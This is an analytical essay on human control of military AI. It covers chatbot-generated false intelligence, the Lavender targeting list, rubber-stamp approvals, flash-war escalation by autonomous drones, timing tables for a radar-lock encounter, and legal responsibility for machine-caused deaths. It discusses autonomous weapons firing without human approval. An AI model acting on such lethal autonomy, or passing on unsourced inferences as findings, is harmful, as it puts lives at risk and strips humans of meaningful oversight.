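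One can read the incident as a success for human control. People checked the evidence before anyone boarded the ship and stopped an operation that was already under way. American intelligence also made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the dispute did not lead to war.

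Several people handled the false report before anyone questioned it. Adding approvers does little good if they all rely on the same document. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information, and one source said the error was not an isolated case. A false report that nobody catches may never become a news story, so this one success is weak evidence of how often review works.

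The second reading fits the evidence better, unless it turns out that some procedure triggered the late check. The officials also had time, because planning a boarding and reaching a ship takes hours. A commander facing a radar lock would not have had the chance to look again.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the officers who planned the boarding apparently did not know a chatbot was involved, so they can hardly have trusted it too much. They trusted a familiar kind of document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment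 and harder to see what it is based on. Teaching commanders to be wary of machines won't help if they don't know a machine did the work.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The chatbot's error involved one ship, but when a machine recommends thousands of targets, the people who approve them may not have time to examine any of them properly.

The best-known example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham investigated it for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, and Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *‘Lavender’* reproduces his report. His anonymous intelligence sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had selected someone.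 One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The system's reported error rate was 10 percent. If that applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch the women among them but none of the men.

The Israeli military disputes this account. UPI (2024) reported that military spokesman Nadav Shoshani called Lavender a database for cross-checking existing information and said it was not a list of people whom forces may attack. UPI was unsure what distinction he was drawing, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. Shoshani also said analysts must examine each target independently. GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* reports that an intelligence officer and a field commander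 must also approve each target.

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that they agree, at least in part, that the machine does the first review, and that the important question is how much vetting follows. The formal rules and actual practice could also both be as described if officers gave the two required approvals with little checking.

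Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any individual approval, when someone chose how certain the system had to be about a person. That choice affected thousands of people, and the officers who later approved individual targets were applying it.

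### The arithmetic of approval

The number of recommendations a person can approve in an hour is 3,600 divided by the seconds spent on each. The table applies this to 1,000 targets, reportedly the number American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran.

| Time for each review | Approvals per person per hour | Working hours for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 5.6 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 17 |
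| 5 minutes | 12 | 83 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 167 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 500 |

A large military has enough people to review targets carefully if it wants to. Sixty-three people working one eight-hour shift could spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets. A hundred analysts could have given each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's reported list ten minutes in about eight working days, although The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence source said having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". Ten minutes may not be enough to judge whether someone is a fighter, but it is thirty times what Abraham's source described. Extra reviewers do not give the commander more time, though. A commander who had to approve 1,000 targets personally in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, without sleeping.

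Armed forces buy these systems partly to save staff. The American system, the Maven Smart System, gathers data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In an eight-hour shift, 20 people could spend nearly ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but only if they did nothing else.

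In the Iran war, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also uses the Claude chatbot as one part of a much larger system, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven enabled the first day's strikes. This doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners usually prepare many of the targets for an opening attack well in advance.

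One of the places hit that day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Keating says more than 150 people died, most of them children, though reported tolls differ. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data that had probably entered the system, but nobody has established what part Maven or any other AI played. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

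If old data was the cause, a longer review might not have saved the school. A reviewer could spend half an hour confirming that a building matched its database entry and still miss that the entry was years out of date. The reviewer would have needed a recent picture, or at least the date of the old one.

### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

Two Cold War incidents have become standard examples of how people judge machine warnings, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but his report would have influenced the people who did.

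Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* crew's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. That may overstate what Aegis did, because it left the crew to identify the plane. But its readings pointed to an airliner, so its information was still better than the crew's judgement.

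Petrov distrusted a machine that was wrong, and the *Vincennes* crew disregarded one that was right, so always trusting the machine or always trusting the human would have failed in one of the two cases. Petrov could check the alarm against other information. The system showed only five missiles, while he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he knew the satellite system was new. The captain of the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than four minutes to decide. He depended largely on his crew's reports, including the mistaken one that the airliner was descending.

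We cannot count on future officers to act as Petrov did, because even another officer on duty that night might have passed on the alarm. AI could also make conflicting evidence harder to notice. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack, Petrov might not have seen that the two disagreed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information even where they agree that only humans may order a nuclear launch.

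### What real approval needs

Approval is a real decision only if the approver can catch a bad recommendation and act on it. These cases suggest that doing so takes time, independent information, knowledge of the source, and freedom to refuse.

The time an officer needs to review a recommendation depends on what they have to check. If it takes four minutes to call up a recent picture of a building and compare it with the old one, even an experienced officer cannot do so within a two-minute limit. Armed forces could measure how long such checks take during exercises and set the pace of recommendations accordingly.

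Approvers need information from a source other than the recommendation. Several officers who read the same report on the Chinese ship provided little more protection than one would have. Someone who checked the manifest without the chatbot might have found the error on the first day. It may also help if approvers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiment did.

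Knowing the source of a claim means knowing who or what produced it, from which data, and how old the data is. Adding a line to the ship report to explain that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from a manifest would have taken almost no effort, and might have prompted the closer look much earlier. The label should stay attached when someone copies the claim into another document, because the analyst's second use of AI made a guess look like an ordinary finding.

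Freedom to refuse depends partly on rank and rules, but also on what happens to people who refuse. An officer whose superiors count targets approved per shift will learn not to refuse many. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, tired people will approve. A system should also treat no response as a refusal, because if it attacks unless someone objects in time, an officer who is merely distracted has in effect approved the attack.

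In the radar-lock case, A can meet some of these conditions in advance. It can show the commander where the system's estimate comes from and promise that nobody will be punished for losing an uncrewed aircraft. But the commander would still have only three seconds and no independent evidence, so an order to fire in that time would mostly repeat the software's conclusion. Ordering the aircraft to turn away would give the commander more time and a chance to see how B responds. If B's fighter breaks off, the lock was probably a warning. If it follows and keeps its radar on the aircraft, the commander has evidence of B's intentions that did not come from the software.

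## Could autonomous forces escalate before anyone decides?

Turning away from the radar lock gives A's commander time only if nobody has already fired. If A and B both fly uncrewed aircraft that may fire without human approval, the aircraft could react to each other before anyone on the ground has seen what is happening. Paul Scharre calls the result a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to stock trading, where programs act within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene.

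Altmann and Sauer (2017) set out the argument in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, starting with competition between rivals. Signals can take up to a few seconds to travel from a remotely operated aircraft to its operator and back, and the operator may want minutes to think. An aircraft that needs no operator avoids both delays, so each side has a reason to remove the human before its rival does.

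Altmann and Sauer imagine a political crisis that brings two opposing forces close together. Both use swarms, groups of aircraft that coordinate their own movements. Each side fears losing its swarm to a surprise attack, so it programs the swarm to dodge or shoot back within a fraction of a second. Then one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or an aircraft malfunctions and swerves. The swarm fires, and the other side's software detects a real attack and fires back.

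Testing can't rule out autonomous forces escalating before anyone decides, because each side will never get the other's software to practise against. Nor does a person check an alarm before the forces react to it. In the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and officers used that time to find the mistake.

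The argument applies only if both governments have authorized their machines to fire. Altmann and Sauer accept that it doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons. B's fighter has a pilot, so after the original radar lock at most one side could escalate automatically, and a flash war requires both.

### What happened to the stock market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points, roughly 9 percent, and regained much of the loss within half an hour. Regulators later traced the crash to one investor's large automated order to sell futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The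 exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

Each program followed a rule that made sense to its owner, but together they produced a crash that none of the owners wanted. Altmann and Sauer give a less serious example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million on Amazon. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the price.

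Battlefields have no circuit breakers like the five-second halt, as Scharre pointed out in an article summarised by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works. The exchange could stop every trader at once because they had all agreed to its rules, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. In war, A can stop its own aircraft, but no authority can stop A's and B's together, and a pilot's death cannot be reversed.

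Another difference makes a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, whereas a fighter carries a handful of missiles that take seconds or minutes to reach their targets. Once the missiles have been fired, the fight pauses until someone sends more aircraft. The danger is greatest where weapons act about as fast as the software, as with cyberattacks, lasers and combat at very short range. Elsewhere, machines could start a battle in seconds, but turning it into a war would probably require people, or many more machines with permission to fire.

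### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND tested the idea in a wargame published in 2020. Its players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominated the region and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead researcher Yuna Wong says her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed.

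The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, has described the game move by move. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

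China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in harbour, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

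Those were the first deaths in the game. Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she recalls that the deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but it is hard to see where this happened in the Sasakawa account. Human players appear to have thought about both the sinking of the submarine and the missile attack before choosing them. The machines seem to have contributed by making a move that the other side could not interpret and by providing targets that players thought they could destroy with little consequence. China's players may have seen sinking an empty cargo ship as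 a small step.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger than when machines decide and people face the danger. The American and Japanese forces mostly had the first arrangement, while China's more often had the second. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves, and China declared victory at the end. Different players might have stopped at the cargo ship, so this one game shows that such a sequence is possible but not how probable it is.

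### Nobody to avenge

The early part of RAND's game, in which states lost machines without going to war, fits other evidence. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

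All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an Army colonel on one of them announced that "the gloves are off". None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Most of the drone teams still wanted to discourage further attacks, for instance with a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights.

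Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, which suggests that deaths do not explain the whole difference. Both samples came from the American military, and elected leaders, who have to face voters, might react differently.

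Real incidents also suggest that shooting down a drone provokes less retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft, but they don't settle the matter. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk in June 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the Global Hawk incident could easily have started a wider war and did not because the aircraft was a drone.

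That claim is too strong, because the United States had also planned air strikes over the same drone and called them off late. The death of a crew doesn't always lead to retaliation either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack. A leader who already wants to show restraint can do so more easily when the aircraft had no crew.

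### More clashes, smaller ones

Lin-Greenberg also thinks drones make confrontations more frequent but usually less intense. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he told an audience there that this happens because leaders send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew. In another wargame, he found that rivals also shoot at drones more readily.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two effects combine. Suppose that crewed patrols lead to 100 tense encounters a year, that one encounter in 100 ends with an aircraft shot down, and that one shootdown in 10 leads to wider fighting. That makes 0.1 wider conflicts a year. Uncrewed patrols might double the encounters to 200 and raise the share that end in a shootdown to three in 100, but cut the chance that a shootdown spreads to one in 100. There would then be six times as many shootdowns, but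 only 0.06 wider conflicts a year.

Suppose the uncrewed aircraft can now fire on their own, and they wrongly shoot down a crewed aircraft in one encounter in 400. With 200 encounters a year, this happens once every two years. If one in 10 of these shootdowns leads to wider fighting, as before, they add 0.05 conflicts a year. That brings the total to 0.11, slightly worse than with crewed patrols.

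Evidence that states tolerate the loss of a drone doesn't support letting drones shoot. The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's experiment was unarmed and flown remotely by people. If B shoots down A's uncrewed fighter, A's leaders can choose not to retaliate, but B's leaders will find that much harder if the fighter has killed their pilot.

### What uncrewed fighters could do by late 2026

The US Air Force has two models of Collaborative Combat Aircraft on order, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. In July 2026 it announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A did the same in November, firing from an internal weapons bay, which helps the aircraft stay hidden from radar. Australia has fired an AIM-120 from a similar aircraft, the MQ-28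 Ghost Bat. The US Air Force wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

These aircraft already do much of their flying without help. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) describes a test in which software flew a four-hour mission under a single operator on the ground. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in the air, and the aircraft worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks itself.

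The Air Force says that the aircraft will not release weapons autonomously and that a human operator will make that decision (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). An Anduril vice president quoted by Daily Sabah describes the operator as "on the loop" while the aircraft carries out its mission plan and returns to land. Both descriptions can be true, since the operator only supervises the flying but must approve any shot.

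Turkey's Kizilelma is further into service. Its maker, Baykar, announced in November 2026 that it had delivered three. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* calls them the first uncrewed fighters in any country's inventory. A year earlier, one had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range. Two have also flown in close formation and patrolled a set route without pilots steering them. Baykar has announced a lot about this kind of autonomy, but not who approves a shot. Turkey's position in Geneva would allow a commander to authorise self-protection before take-off, though that does not mean the Kizilelma has such orders.

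An aircraft that can find a target, fly into position and launch a missile on command has nearly everything it needs to attack without a command. Altmann and Sauer observe that the remaining difference may be as small as a checkbox in the software. An opposing pilot can't see that setting, and so can't tell whether the aircraft needs a command to fire.

Autonomous flight can cause a crisis even when a person controls every weapon. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan and the Chinese pilot died, although neither side had fired. An uncrewed aircraft that misjudged a close pass could cause a similar collision.

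### The radar lock, second by second

The time A's commander has depends mainly on distance. Assume the two aircraft are flying straight at each other, 8 kilometres apart, when B's radar locks on. Each flies at 265 metres a second, or about Mach 0.9 at high altitude, which is the Kizilelma's top speed according to Yeni Şafak's *Baykar delivers 1st 3 Kizilelma unmanned fighter jets to security forces*. Missiles average 1,000 metres a second. The data link takes one second in each direction, and A's aircraft needs one second to release a missile after the lock or an order. The commander needs three seconds to decide.

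If B fires at the moment of the lock, its missile and A's aircraft close on each other at 1,265 metres a second and meet after 6.3 seconds. The table shows what A can do in that time.

| Seconds after the lock | A's aircraft may fire on its own | A's commander must approve the shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's radar locks on | B's radar locks on |
| 1 | Aircraft fires; the lock appears on the commander's screen | The lock appears on the commander's screen |
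| 2 | The launch appears on the screen | Commander is deciding |
| 4 | Commander is deciding whether to cancel | Commander orders the shot |
| 5 | Commander orders the missile to abort | Order reaches the aircraft |
| 6 | Abort order reaches the aircraft | Aircraft fires |
| 6.3 | B's missile would hit, if B fired at the lock | B's missile would hit, if B fired at the lock |
| 6.9 | A's missile hits B's fighter | A's missile is in flight |
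| 9.8 | | A's missile hits B's fighter |

If a human must approve the shot, the commander has to order it within 4.3 seconds of the lock, or A could lose its aircraft. The commander first sees the lock after one second, which leaves 3.3 seconds to think. But the commander can still spare B's pilot by doing nothing, and if that turns out to be a mistake, A loses an aircraft.

If the aircraft is allowed to fire on its own, it launches its missile just as the commander learns of the lock. An abort order could still save B's pilot, but only if the missile can receive one, the link holds and the commander sends it within 5.9 seconds of the lock. If the missile has no abort function, the last person on A's side who could have changed the outcome is whoever allowed the aircraft to fire on its own, perhaps hours earlier. B's pilot has a few seconds to dodge or shoot back.

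Each extra kilometre of distance gives the commander about 0.8 seconds more to think, so a lock at 40 kilometres would leave 28.6 seconds. Real missiles slow down over long distances, which would add a little more time.

If both aircraft are uncrewed and allowed to fire without human approval, B's could launch at two seconds and hit A's at 7.5. Both aircraft would be destroyed within eight seconds of the lock, leaving the commanders little or no time to call the missiles back. This is the fastest version of the encounter, but nobody dies, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that both governments might choose not to retaliate. The encounter becomes much more dangerous if other aircraft or ships have orders to treat the loss as the start of an attack and fire back.

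### Brakes and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to set A's aircraft to hold fire and turn away. A hard turn back towards home would finish about 15 seconds after the lock. B's fighter would then be a little over 4 kilometres away if it had kept its course. The turn exposes A's aircraft to a shot from behind, so A has to be willing to lose it.

The aircraft also needs a rule for when its data link fails and the commander can't give it orders. It could hold fire and fly home. In peacetime A would lose little more than a patrol, but in a war an enemy could send the aircraft home by jamming their data links. A will therefore want a second setting that lets cut-off aircraft fight on. Switching between the two settings is dangerous because leaders will be tempted to do it during a crisis, when a false alarm is most likely. They may also switch to signal resolve, as RAND's players did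 with different autonomy settings, but China's lack of reaction to the automatic missile defences suggests that a rival may not respond as intended.

A could gain time by keeping its armed autonomous aircraft well away from B's. At 0.8 seconds a kilometre, a 50-kilometre gap would give the commander about 40 seconds. But both states claim the same stretch of sea, so a state that stays away gives up part of its claim. Distance also gives ships and bases less protection against long-range weapons. In *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile*, Kabakcı (2026) reports that a Kizilelma hit a target at sea from more than 120 kilometres away. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to keep autonomous forces apart, or to bar them from attacking nuclear weapons, but doubt that any state able to build such forces would accept the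 loss of capability.

A forced pause after each shot comes closest to the stock exchange's five-second halt. After every shot, A's aircraft would need a person's permission to fire again, which is a strict version of the limit on engagements that Norway wanted in Geneva. For a swarm, the limit would have to cover the whole group. Otherwise, a swarm the size of the one the Pentagon flew in 2016, with 103 micro-drones, could attack 103 times before anyone had to approve anything, even if each drone had only one shot. The pause would be a serious military disadvantage if B has several aircraft and no pause of its own, since A's aircraft would have to wait while B's kept shooting. Exempting shots at incoming missiles would reduce that disadvantage without putting any pilot at risk.

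Setting up hotlines sacrifices the least military advantage, but they are far too slow for the first ten seconds. They help afterwards, when A's leaders want to tell B's that the shot was a mistake before B decides how to respond. B has to answer the call, and governments don't always do so. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides could also agree beforehand on how uncrewed aircraft should behave near each other, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes. If B's leaders already knew that A's aircraft hold fire after one shot, they would have less reason to assume a second was coming.

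## Who answers for a shared decision?

If A's aircraft kills B's pilot by mistake, B's government and the pilot's family will want to know who is to blame. Engineers wrote the software, ministers approved the patrol's orders, and a commander may have had a few seconds to stop the missile. All of them contributed to the death, and each can blame someone else. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame in such cases. The narrower legal questions are whether anyone committed a crime and what A owes B.

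### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm that a machine causes and for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaurs, applied the idea to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a future uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's software has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asked whom to try instead:

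1. A state fights justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin.
2. The programmer is to blame for careless work. But if the makers warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control.
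3. The commanding officer answers for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
4. The machine cannot take the blame unless we can punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us to sympathy. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.
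5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still closer to artillery.

Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval does not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot who relies on software to mark aircraft as friendly or hostile may shoot down the wrong one because the software was wrong. The argument therefore also applies to decision-support systems, including the one that A's commander sees on screen.

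### Can everyone be blameless?

The third step is the weakest, because an officer who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is already at fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to find out what could go wrong. When it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame, despite being unable to control or predict what it did. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care, and Königs complains that those who believe in the gap have not described such a case clearly.

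Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them. The children may not be to blame for the killings they committed, but Kony certainly is. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes.

These replies apply to an officer who knew the weapon was unpredictable, but not to one who had good reason to think it was safe. Simpson and Müller compare the second case to a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is. But a once-in-300-years flood could destroy it without anyone being at fault, because strengthening every bridge against such floods would waste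 money. They concede that autonomous weapons will also cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but think this can be acceptable if the required standard of reliability distributes the risks fairly.

On this account, ministers who let A's aircraft fly with a known rate of wrongful attacks would answer for accepting that rate, even though nobody chose the particular death. But unlike people who cross a bridge, B's pilots would bear the risk of A's software without benefiting from it, so it is hard to see what error rate would be fair to them in peacetime.

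Two other replies assign responsibility within the military. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A minister who had to sign one would probably ask more questions before a patrol. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and a criminal court could not convict on the agreement alone.

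The American legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that an accountability gap exists but points out that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, usually without committing a crime. In his view, autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors when each helps to cause the other. She cites an account of how blame already disappears in air strikes. The person who prepares the target feels pressed to give a low casualty estimate, the commander relies on it, and both conclude that the fault lies elsewhere.

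When software contributes to a decision, people can blame it for the outcome, but it could also make responsibility easier to trace. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, points out that an AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Investigators can't get such a record from a pilot's memory. The system must be designed to keep this record, though, and the record may not explain why the software weighed the information as it did.

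### A weapon is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can already be held liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent violations by the people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 86 makes superiors answerable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it.

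Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out when superiors are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes. Civilian superiors, such as ministers, are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. In both cases, the superior must also have failed to take reasonable measures.

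Some lawyers would treat an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate, since the commander can direct, restrict and withdraw it. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) objects that a commander can do this with any weapon. Command responsibility requires "effective control", which ICC judges have defined as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes or to refer them to the authorities. A's commander can switch the aircraft off but cannot discipline it or send it for trial.

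Some countries punish companies even though companies, like machines, cannot suffer. Spadaro distinguishes this from holding a machine legally responsible, because fining a company affects the people who run and own it, while reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves the usual aims of punishment.

A superior's liability also requires an underlying crime, which normally requires a guilty state of mind. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that the physical act, such as hitting civilians, is enough, because a superior can be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse like mental illness. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can form criminal intent. Her reading fits the treaties better, since Article 87 refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons".

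Superiors can still answer for the people who use the machine. A colonel who does nothing after learning that operators have set an aircraft to attack fishing boats has failed to control those operators. But in the case of the radar lock, killing B's pilot over open water probably breaks no rule of targeting, so there is no war crime for which a superior could be liable under command responsibility, whether or not the aircraft counts as a subordinate.

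Prosecutors could also charge a commander directly for deploying the weapon, but moral fault is often not enough for a conviction. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who accepts a 1 in 400 chance of hitting a ferry does not meet that standard, even if the risk is outrageous. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people for failing to supervise and for taking foreseeable risks. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting.

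The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* questions whether it is fair to ask what commanders "should have known" about AI systems, because it is unclear what they can foresee. This uncertainty is a reason for leniency towards an officer who was misled about a system, but an officer who knew that nobody could foresee its effects should not have used it.

### The crime of starting a war

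The crime that fits an unlawful war is aggression, which Article 8 *bis* of the Rome Statute defines as planning, preparing, initiating or carrying out an act of aggression. The act must be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. This limits the crime to the most serious uses of force, according to crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*. The accused must also be in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2011) calls aggression a "leadership crime" that would never cover ordinary soldiers.

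The second limit applies to accomplices too. An analyst who operates a decision-support system, or an engineer who builds one, may have influenced a war more than some ministers did, but neither directs the state. The ICC cannot try the system itself because it can try only natural persons. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg used a wider test, which covered people able to "shape or influence" policy and might have included a powerful adviser. The present test is based on authority and gives little weight to influence, so even if a leader always does what the software recommends, a prosecutor could charge only the leader.

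Leaders can also defend themselves by citing the software's output. Under the *Amendments to the Elements of Crimes* (2017), prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the use of force unlawful, but not that the accused evaluated its legality. A head of government who believed a false warning of invasion may not have known those facts.

The radar lock is unlikely to lead to an aggression trial. One missile fired at one aircraft is probably too small an act, and a commander who controls a single patrol is too junior. The court also has no jurisdiction over aggression by nationals of states that have not joined the Rome Statute, including the United States, Russia and China, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation. All three can veto a referral.

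### What the state owes

B's government has a much better claim against A than against any of the people involved. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. Under the general rules on state responsibility, this includes acts that exceed a soldier's authority or violate orders. A could not avoid responsibility by showing that an officer had changed the aircraft's settings without permission, or that nobody in government understood the software.

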